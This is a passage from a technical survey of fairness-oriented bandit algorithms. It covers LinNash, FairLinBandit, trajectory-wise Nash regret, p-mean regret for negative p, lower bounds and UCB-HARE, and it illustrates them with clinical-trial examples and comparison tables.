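One way is to follow a D-optimal design, which estimates θ as precisely as possible by choosing each arm's share λ_x of the pulls to maximise the determinant of Σ λ_x x xᵀ. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that these shares also minimise the largest variance among the arms' estimated means. After n pulls, that variance is at most d/n times the variance of a single reward. There is always a D-optimal design that uses at most d(d + 1)/2 arms. In the example, the design gives half the pulls to a full dose of A and half to a full dose of B, because smaller doses of A provide weaker evidence about the same drug.

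LinNash works through these arms in a fixed order, so the design alone could leave an early patient with no chance of a good arm. The other outcome of the coin flip prevents this. The smallest convex shape that contains all the arms is, in this example, the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Every point in it is the average of some lottery over arms. The John ellipsoid is the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the shape. For the triangle, it is an ellipse centred at (1/3, 1/3) that touches each side at its midpoint. Stretching a John ellipsoid by a factor of d around its centre always covers the whole shape, and here the doubled ellipse passes through all three corners.

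LinNash draws an arm from a lottery whose average is the centre. The lottery needs at most d + 1 arms, and in the triangle each corner has probability one third. The expected reward is at least μ/(d + 1), because the line from the best arm to the centre, extended by 1/d of its length, ends inside the ellipsoid, where the reward can't be negative. Reward changes at a constant rate along the line, so the centre has at least 1/(d + 1) of the best arm's reward. In the example, the line runs from (0, 1) through (1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 0), and the reward falls from 1 to 1/3 to 0. Adding more arms along the bottom edge does not change any of these values.

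With the coin toss, every exploring patient has an expected reward of at least μ/(2(d + 1)). If a fraction f of patients explore, the geometric mean falls by a fraction of at most about f log(2(d + 1)), or 3.1f when d = 10.

The lottery can't replace the design. If a third of a dose of each drug were also an arm, the lottery could consist of that arm alone, and the learner would never find out which drug was working. But the learner could drop the lottery and take the design's pulls in random order. The precision guarantee implies that μ² is at most d times the average squared mean reward under the design. No mean exceeds μ, so the average squared mean reward is at most μ times the average mean reward, which must therefore be at least μ/d. That is slightly better than the ellipsoid's guarantee. In the example, drug B would go to half of the patients treated during exploration, rather than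 a third of them.

### LinNash's bounds and the exponent 5/4

After exploring, LinNash runs in phases that double in length. In each phase it computes a new design for the remaining arms, estimates θ again, and eliminates arms that look clearly worse than the best. The margins it uses for elimination are proportional to the square root of an estimated reward, as in the Nash confidence bound.

Such margins make sense only if low rewards are less noisy. Sawarni and colleagues therefore assume positive, sub-Poisson rewards, whose variance is at most ν times their mean. Rewards between 0 and 1 satisfy this with ν = 1. For K arms in d dimensions, they state a Nash regret bound of order √(dν/T), up to logarithmic factors in T, d and K. With 10,000 arms in 80 dimensions, √(d/T) is about 11 times smaller than the √(K/T) rate for unrelated arms.

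With infinitely many arms, a bound that contains log K is useless, and the margins must hold in every direction at once. The resulting bound is of order d^(5/4)√(ν/T).

The exponent 5/4 on d comes from how the proof bounds the noise. The error of an estimate is a weighted sum of the noise in n rewards. If the weights are scaled so that their squares sum to 1, this sum has variance at most νμ, because each reward does. The proof instead uses the product of ν, the largest weight, which can be √(d/n), and the weighted sum of the mean rewards, which can be μ√n. This product can be νμ√d, which is too large by a factor of √d. Covering every direction adds a factor of d, and converting the error into one for a single arm adds a factor of d/n. The squared margin is therefore of order d^(5/2)νμ/n, so the margin scales with d as d^(5/4).

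A Bernstein-type inequality uses the squared weights directly and would replace d^(5/2) with d². With shorter exploration and narrower margins, LinNash would then have regret of order d√(ν/T).

It would also close a gap in the published proofs, where one step holds only if no observation has a negative weight. Suppose arms (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a mean of 0.5. The arm (1/2, −1/2) then has a mean of zero, but its estimate is half the difference between the other two arms' noisy estimates, so a margin based on its own estimated reward can be far too narrow. For finitely many arms, basing every margin on the highest estimated reward fixes the proof without changing the rate.

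Sawarni and colleagues compared LinNash with Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible θ at random in each round and picks the best arm for it. They tuned both algorithms first. With the published constants, LinNash's exploration alone would have taken about 27,000 rounds. On 10,000 arms in 80 dimensions with rewards of 0 or 1, LinNash's Nash regret fell notably faster than Thompson sampling's over 50,000 rounds.

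### A stopping rule that depends on the best reward

Sawarni and colleagues conjectured that order d/√T is achievable with infinitely many arms. Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury (2026), in *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits*, prove this with an algorithm called FairLinBandit. It explores with the same coin toss as LinNash but lets the data determine when to stop. For Nash regret, exploration ends once the round number t satisfies

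t > 900σ²d² log T / (b − m)²,

where b is the highest estimated mean reward, m = √(48σ²d² log T / t) is a margin for error, and b must exceed m. As before, σ describes how noisy the rewards are. The learner checks the condition at the end of blocks that double in length, and it keeps all its earlier data.

Exploration then lasts on the order of σ²d² log T / μ² rounds, long enough to make every arm's margin small compared with μ. After that, FairLinBandit switches to a standard algorithm for average regret, either LinUCB, which picks the arm with the highest estimate plus margin, or phased elimination.

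With high probability, the learner then pulls only arms with a mean of at least μ/2, as with Welfarist-UCB. A patient who loses a fraction x of μ lowers the log of the product by −log(1 − x), which is at most 2x when x is at most 1/2. Nash regret in this phase is therefore at most about twice the ordinary average regret, which for LinUCB is of order σd log T / √T. This removes the need for margins that depend on the estimated reward and for the inequality that produced the exponent 5/4.

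Exploration adds Nash regret of order σ²d²/(μT), ignoring logarithms. Since Nash regret can't exceed μ, this contribution is at most of order σd/√T. The total is of order σd log T / √T. Average regret has a known lower bound of order d/√T, from problems whose arms are the corners of a d-dimensional cube. Nash regret is never lower than average regret, so the same bound applies to it, and FairLinBandit is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

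This table leaves out constants and logarithms and sets ν = σ = 1.

| Algorithm | Arms | Bound on Nash regret | d = 100, T = 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinNash | Finitely many | √(dν/T) | 0.001 |
| LinNash | Infinitely many | d^(5/4) √(ν/T) | 0.032 |
| FairLinBandit | Infinitely many | σd/√T | 0.010 |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | Infinitely many | d/√T | 0.010 |

Sarkar and colleagues attribute the old exponent to a bottleneck in LinNash's design, but given the Bernstein argument, the cause seems to have been the choice of inequality. FairLinBandit has a clearer advantage in allowing all sub-Gaussian rewards, including negative ones. LinNash doesn't handle sub-Gaussian rewards well even when they are positive, because one with mean m is generally guaranteed to be sub-Poisson only with ν = σ²/m, which grows without bound as m approaches zero.

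FairLinBandit can also use other algorithms after exploration, with an adjusted stopping rule. For finitely many arms, Sarkar and colleagues sketch how SupLinUCB would give a Nash regret bound of order σ√(d/T). Thompson sampling would give a looser bound of order d^(3/2)/√T, because its known per-round guarantee is weaker.

As with Welfarist-UCB, adaptive exploration takes longer when even the best arm has a low mean reward. With d = 10, σ = 1/2 and 100 million rounds, exploration lasts between 0.4 and 1.4 million rounds if μ = 1, according to the proof. If μ = 0.1, it lasts 100 times longer, which is at least 40% of all rounds. LinNash's version for infinitely many arms explores for about 2.3 million rounds in both cases.

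### Tests on search-ranking data

Sarkar and colleagues built test problems from two datasets for ranking search results. MSLR-WEB10K has 10,000 queries, with up to 908 documents each and 135 features per document. They averaged the features of all documents at the same position in the ranking, which gave 908 arms, and then reduced the feature vectors to ten dimensions. They estimated θ by regression on the data. The Yahoo dataset has 36,000 queries, with up to 139 documents each and 699 features. They simulated each reward as its linear mean, between 0 and 1, plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the tests don't show whether real rewards are close to linear.

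Over 100 million rounds, both versions of FairLinBandit reduced Nash regret much faster than LinNash on both datasets. In a shorter run of 10 million rounds, LinNash was unstable, which Sarkar and colleagues attribute to its wide margins. With the published constants for infinitely many arms, ν = 1 and a best reward of 1, LinNash couldn't eliminate any arm during the first 3.8 million rounds.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to LinNash. With 908 arms, its version for finite sets would apply, and the gap needed to eliminate an arm would be at least six times smaller. Normal noise also produces negative rewards, which LinNash's assumptions exclude. The better exponent can't explain much of the difference, because d^(5/4) is only 1.8 times d in ten dimensions. The tests also estimated each round's expected reward from only ten runs, which tends to overstate Nash regret because an underestimate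 lowers the logarithm more than an equally large overestimate raises it.

The LinUCB version had lower regret than the elimination version but became very slow in long runs on MSLR-WEB10K.

| Rounds | LinNash | FairLinBandit with elimination | FairLinBandit with LinUCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 865 s | 273 s | 745 s |
| 10 million | 1,283 s | 993 s | 7,226 s |
| 100 million | 4,213 s | 3,944 s | 58,201 s |

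LinUCB compares all 908 arms in every round, whereas the elimination version updates its choices only between phases. As a result, 100 million rounds take 16 hours with LinUCB and just over one hour with the elimination version.

### Other p-means

FairLinBandit's bound also holds for every p-mean with p between 0 and 1, because these means are never below the geometric mean. For negative p, the bound grows to order

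σ d^(1+|p|/2) max(1, |p|) / √T,

up to logarithms and a factor that depends only on p. The extra power of d comes from exploration. An exploring patient may expect only μ/(2(d + 1)), and a p-mean with p = −q gives that patient's term (2(d + 1))^q times the size of a term for someone with the best arm. The cost of exploration therefore rises from order σ²d²/(μT) to order σ²d^(2+q)/(μT). Setting this equal to μ gives σd^(1+q/2)/√T. For p below −1, the stopping rule also makes exploration p² times longer.

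Part of this increase is unavoidable when |p| is large. *Price of Fairness in Bandits* (Sarkar et al.) proves a lower bound of order σ√(K^|p|/T) for K unrelated arms, where d = K. Combining this with the lower bound for average regret gives the last column below, which again omits constants and logarithms and sets σ = 1.

| p | Upper bound, d = 10 and T = 100 million | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
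| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| −1 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| −2 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| −4 | 0.4 | 0.01 |

The lower bound starts to rise only when p falls below −2, where d^(|p|/2) exceeds d. Below −2, the two bounds differ by a factor of d|p|. Regret also rose as p fell in the simulations, but these used only one algorithm's exploration rule, so they can't show how much of the rise another rule could avoid. Sarkar and colleagues say that their lower-bound argument, which tracks how quickly a learner can gather information about the best arm, can be adapted to linear bandits more generally.

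## Stricter measures: whole trajectories and more weight on the worst-off

A trial can have low Nash regret even if many patients did badly, because every patient had some chance, however small, of getting the good drug. One stricter measure multiplies patients' actual outcomes instead of their expected outcomes. Another keeps the expected outcomes but replaces the geometric mean with a p-mean for p below 0, which puts more weight on the worst-off.

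### Three places for the expectation

Let μ again be the best drug's mean benefit. Let m_t be the mean benefit of the drug that patient t actually receives, and let x_t be that patient's outcome. There are three ways to define regret with a geometric mean:

1. μ − (E[m_1] × … × E[m_T])^(1/T), which is Nash regret.
2. μ − E[(m_1 × … × m_T)^(1/T)], which Ghosh calls trajectory-wise Nash regret.
3. μ − E[(x_1 × … × x_T)^(1/T)], which uses realised rewards.

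The table compares them for a trial with 100 patients and two drugs, one that cures 90% of patients and one that cures 10%.

| Plan | Nash regret | Trajectory-wise regret | Regret with realised rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the good drug | 0 | 0 | 0.900 |
| The first ten get the weak drug | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.900 |
| A coin toss for each of the first twenty | 0.100 | 0.177 | 0.900 |
| One coin toss decides for all 100 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.900 |
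| A separate coin toss for each of the 100 | 0.400 | 0.598 | 0.900 |

Barman and colleagues defined all three versions when they introduced Nash regret, and used the concavity of the geometric mean to prove that regret never falls from one version to the next. The last column shows why they rejected the third version.

They preferred the first version to the second because it evaluates each person's outcome ex ante. The benchmark μ is an expected value, so it makes sense to compare it with each patient's expected outcome. On this view, a patient who faced the same odds as everyone else and had a bad outcome has no grounds to complain about the trial's design.

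Ghosh argues for the second version on the grounds that a clinical trial happens only once. Each patient gets one treatment, and those who get the weak drug aren't compensated by other runs in which they would have got the good one. Nash regret also ignores how the patients' draws are related. In the last two rows of the table, every patient has an even chance of the good drug, so Nash regret is the same. But a single toss gives all 100 patients the same drug, while separate tosses give about half of them the weak one, and only the trajectory-wise measure distinguishes the two cases.

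The single toss isn't obviously better. The expected number of cures is 50 under both plans, and the single toss has a 50% chance of giving everyone the weak drug. Ghosh also appeals to investment and evolution, where returns or offspring multiply from one period to the next, so one disastrous period can ruin a whole run. (The Kelly criterion for investors maximises expected log wealth, not, as Ghosh writes, expected wealth.) Patients' benefits don't compound this way, so the analogy gives little support for multiplying them.

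The second version also averages over some luck, since it uses the mean benefit of a patient's drug instead of the patient's actual outcome. On a single run, it depends only on how many patients get each drug. With two drugs, it therefore ranks runs as the ordinary average does, since both measures improve when fewer patients get the worse drug. With three or more drugs, the rankings can differ. If the drugs have mean benefits of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01, one patient on the worst drug adds about as much to the trajectory-wise loss as eight patients on the middle one, but only about as much as two under the ordinary average.

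### Regret on a single run

Ghosh's analysis starts from an exact identity. For any run in which every chosen drug has a positive mean,

(m_1 × … × m_T)^(1/T) = μ e^(−R), where R = (1/T) Σ log(μ/m_t).

The quantity R is the run's average log-regret. Since 1 − e^(−R) is at most R, the run's regret is at most μR. Taking expectations gives the same inequality for trajectory-wise regret, so a bound on R limits both the regret of a typical run and the average regret over runs.

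The algorithm, RR-NCB, is close to the adaptive version of the Nash confidence bound algorithm. It pulls the arms in rotation until one arm's rewards add up to more than 3,780 log T, and from then on pulls whichever arm has the highest Nash confidence bound.

- The rotation lasts at most on the order of K log T / μ rounds. Each of these rounds adds at most log(1/μ_min) to the sum of logs, where μ_min is the lowest mean of any arm.
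- In the second phase, with high probability, the learner never pulls an arm with a mean of μ/64 or less. For the arms that remain, log(μ/m_t) is at most 64(μ − m_t)/μ, so the log-regret is at most a constant times the ordinary regret divided by μ.

Trajectory-wise regret is therefore at most of order

√(K log T / T) + K log T log(1/μ_min) / T.

The second term shrinks faster as T grows, and trajectory-wise regret is never below average regret. The rate √(K/T) is therefore the best possible up to logarithmic factors. To get a guarantee that holds in a single run with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner replaces log T with log(8KT/δ). With ten arms, a million rounds and δ = 0.01, this raises the leading term by about 30%.

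Much of this was already implicit in the earlier work. Barman and colleagues noted that their bound for the second phase of their first algorithm also holds for the trajectory-wise measure. Random exploration was the obstacle, because an exploring patient expects at least μ/K on average over the random pick, but the drug that patient actually receives may be worse. Ghosh handles this by assuming the worst possible loss in every exploring round. The rotation seems unnecessary for this, since random picks would also try every drug often enough after at most about twice as many rounds. A fixed rotation also brings back the problem of exploring on a schedule, since ordinary Nash regret equals μ if any drug never works.

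The constants in Ghosh's proof are so large that, with ten arms, the leading term falls below 1 only after about half a billion rounds. In simulations with 25 arms and up to 10,000 rounds, trajectory-wise regret was higher than Nash regret, and the gap narrowed as the runs got longer. With the published threshold, the learner would have kept rotating through the arms for all 10,000 rounds, so the simulations presumably used a lower one.

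### When an arm may be worthless

The bound requires every arm to have a positive mean, though the learner doesn't need to know the lowest mean. Ghosh proves that some assumption like this is necessary. A single pull of a zero-mean arm makes the geometric mean of the entire run zero, so expected regret is at least μ times the probability that the learner ever pulls that arm. But the learner can't find out whether an arm is the best one without pulling it.

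Suppose one of ten drugs always works, the other nine never do, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. The run has a positive score only if the first patient gets the good drug. At least one of the ten drugs has at most a one in ten chance of going to the first patient. If that drug is the one that works, regret is at least 0.9 even with a billion patients. Ordinary Nash regret can still approach zero in the same trial.

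A very small positive mean causes a similar problem. In the two-drug example where UCB fails, the bad drug works with probability (2e)^(−T), so log(1/μ_min) grows in proportion to T and the bound is useless. No algorithm could do much better, since giving that drug to a single patient lowers the geometric mean to 0.18. Ghosh's simulations don't test this case, because they varied the lowest mean only between 0.12 and 0.40, where regret barely changed.

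### Why one badly served patient dominates when p is negative

The other way to be stricter keeps the ex ante view. Write q = −p for a positive number q, and let r_t be patient t's expected benefit, as in Nash regret. The p-mean regret is then

μ − ((r_1^(−q) + … + r_T^(−q)) / T)^(−1/q).

A small r_t makes r_t^(−q) very large, and good results for other patients can't offset it. The p-mean is at most T^(1/q) times the lowest expected benefit. If 999 patients have an expected benefit of 1 and one has an expected benefit of 0.01, the geometric mean is 0.995. The p-mean is 0.91 at p = −1, 0.30 at p = −2 and 0.10 at p = −3.

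Krishna and colleagues proved the first regret bounds for negative p in this kind of bandit. Ignoring logarithms, their bound is of order K^(3/4)/T^(1/4) for q up to 1 and √K/T^(1/(4q)) for larger q. At q = 3, halving the second bound takes 4,096 times as many rounds. Much of this slowness comes from a step in the proof that replaces (1 − x)^(1/q) with the lower bound 1 − x^(1/q). When x is at most 1/2, using the better bound 1 − 2x/q would give a rate of T^(−1/4) for every q above 1.

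Welfarist-UCB, Sarkar and colleagues' algorithm with adaptive exploration, restores the usual dependence on T. Exploration lasts on the order of σ²K/μ² rounds, where σ measures how noisy the rewards are. Each patient treated during exploration may add K^q times as much to the sum as a patient who gets the best arm. By the same reasoning as for linear bandits, regret is then at most of order σK^((q+1)/2)/√T.

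The only lower bound at the time, √(K/T), came from average regret. Nobody knew whether fairness required the extra powers of K or whether they resulted from exploring all arms equally. *Price of Fairness in Bandits* (Sarkar et al., July 2026) shows that both contributed. For any fixed q, the best possible regret is of order σ√(K/T) for q ≤ 1 and σ√(K^q/T) for q > 1, up to logarithmic factors.

The next table sets K = 10, T = 100 million and σ = 1, and leaves out logarithms and factors that depend only on q.

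| q | Krishna and colleagues | Welfarist-UCB | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.056 | 0.0006 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 0.056 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.003 |

### Finding a needle in a haystack

The lower bound uses K problems that the learner can't tell apart at first. In each one, a different arm has mean μ, all the others have mean zero, and every reward has normal noise. Let s be the learner's probability of pulling the good arm, averaged over the K problems. It starts at 1/K, and two facts limit how fast it can rise.

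- To pull the good arm with probability s above 1/K, the learner needs a certain amount of information about which arm it is. Reaching 2/K takes an amount of order 1/K.
- One round adds at most sμ²/(2σ²) to this information, because a reward differs from pure noise only when the learner has pulled the good arm. While s is close to 1/K, the gain is at most of order μ²/(σ²K).

Dividing the first amount by the second shows that the learner needs on the order of σ²/μ² rounds to double its chance of choosing the good arm from 1/K to 2/K. Patients in those rounds have an expected reward of at most about 2μ/K, so each adds on the order of K^q times as much to the sum as a patient given the good arm. Together they add as much as T patients given the good arm when μ is about σ√(K^q/T). Regret is then a constant fraction of μ, so the lower bound is on the order of σ√(K^q/T).

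For example, take ten arms, q = 3, σ = 1 and a million patients, so that μ is 0.032. Suppose 2,000 patients expect a tenth of μ and everyone else gets the good arm. The 2,000 are only 0.2% of all patients, but each counts 1,000 times as much as a patient who gets the good arm, so the p-mean falls to 0.69μ. The geometric mean would be 0.995μ.

As q grows without limit, the p-mean approaches the minimum, and learning becomes impossible. In at least one of the K problems, the first patient's expected reward is at most μ/K, so regret based on the minimum is at least μ(1 − 1/K) however long the trial runs.

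### Exploring with an anchor

Uniform exploration keeps the chance of pulling the good arm at 1/K for about K times as many rounds as the lower bound requires. UCB-HARE, the algorithm Sarkar and colleagues propose to match the bound, raises that chance during exploration. It first puts the arms in a random order, then works through pairs of rounds.

1. In one round of each pair, the learner explores. It pulls the arm in position n with a frequency proportional to 1/n, so it soon knows a lot about the first few arms. The schedule comes from listing the divisors of 1, 2, 3 and so on, which gives positions 1, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 4 and so on, leaving out any above K.
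2. In the other round, it pulls the *anchor*, the arm with the highest lower confidence bound, provided that bound is positive. If there is no anchor yet, it pulls the scheduled arm again.
3. A fair coin decides which of the two rounds comes first, so both patients have the same chance of getting the anchor.

The learner switches to ordinary UCB once it has an anchor and has pulled every arm often enough that each arm's margin is small compared with the anchor's lower bound.

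The anchor only has to give patients a reasonable benefit while the search continues, so it need not be the best arm. Once the first n arms have enough data, the best arm is among them with probability n/K. If it is, the anchor's mean is at least 3μ/4 with high probability. A patient's expected benefit at this stage is therefore at least of order μn/K.

In the proof, n rises by one at regular intervals, so the total cost of exploration is proportional to

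K^q (1 + 1/2^q + 1/3^q + … + 1/K^q).

For q above 1, the sum in brackets stays bounded as K grows, so the expression is of order K^q, rather than the K^(q+1) of uniform exploration. With ten arms and q = 3, it is about 1,200, compared with 10,000 for uniform exploration. For q below 1, the expression is of order K, so the rate is no worse than for average regret.

In simulations with 50 arms and a million rounds, UCB-HARE's regret fell faster than that of the two older algorithms at p = −0.5, −2 and −20. Another test had 200 arms, five with means from 200 to 1,000 and the rest with mean 10. Under Welfarist-UCB, patients' expected reward was about 25 throughout exploration, whereas under UCB-HARE it rose in steps as the learner found better anchors.

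At q = 1, Welfarist-UCB and UCB-HARE had similar regret even with 100 arms, although their bounds differ by a factor of ten. That test included a group of arms almost as good as the best one, so uniform exploration was much less harmful than in the worst case. At q = 2 and q = 5, Welfarist-UCB's regret hardly fell from its starting value, while UCB-HARE did better.

UCB-HARE protects patients only in expectation, because some patient still has to try each unpromising drug. Applying a negative p to the drugs patients actually receive would be far more demanding than either change alone. At q = 3, a patient on a drug with a thousandth of the best drug's mean would count a billion times as much as a patient on the best drug. In Ghosh's log-regret, the same patient adds log 1,000, or about 7.

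### How much protection is free

For p between −1 and 1, the best achievable regret has the same rate, √(K/T), but the protection that a given amount of regret implies varies greatly with p. Suppose a trial has a million patients and a regret of 1% of μ. The second column shows how many patients could have an expected benefit of only 1% of μ. The third shows how many rounds a learner with ten arms needs to reach a given accuracy, as a multiple of the number needed for Nash regret, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend only on p.

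| p | Patients who could expect only 1% of μ | Rounds needed relative to Nash regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,101 | 1 |
| 0 | 2,182 | 1 |
| −1 | 102 | 1 |
| −2 | 2 | 10 |
| −3 | 0 | 100 |

Moving from p = 0 to p = −1 therefore cuts the number of patients who could be this badly off by a factor of about 21, without worsening the regret rate. It also largely removes the loophole where a one-in-a-million chance of a coin toss cut UCB's Nash regret from almost 1 to 0.0004. With p = −1, regret in that example would still be 0.98, because 28 patients have an expected benefit of 0.0000005.

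Below p = −1, the number of rounds needed grows by a factor of K^(q−1), where K is the number of arms. At p = −3, this factor is 100 with ten arms and 10,000 with 100 arms.

When each round is a different person, the regret rates give no reason to choose p = 0 over a lower p. The remaining argument for p = 0 is individual-scale invariance, which matters little when all patients' outcomes are measured in the same unit. A planner who wants to protect early patients could choose p = −1 and keep the same regret rate.
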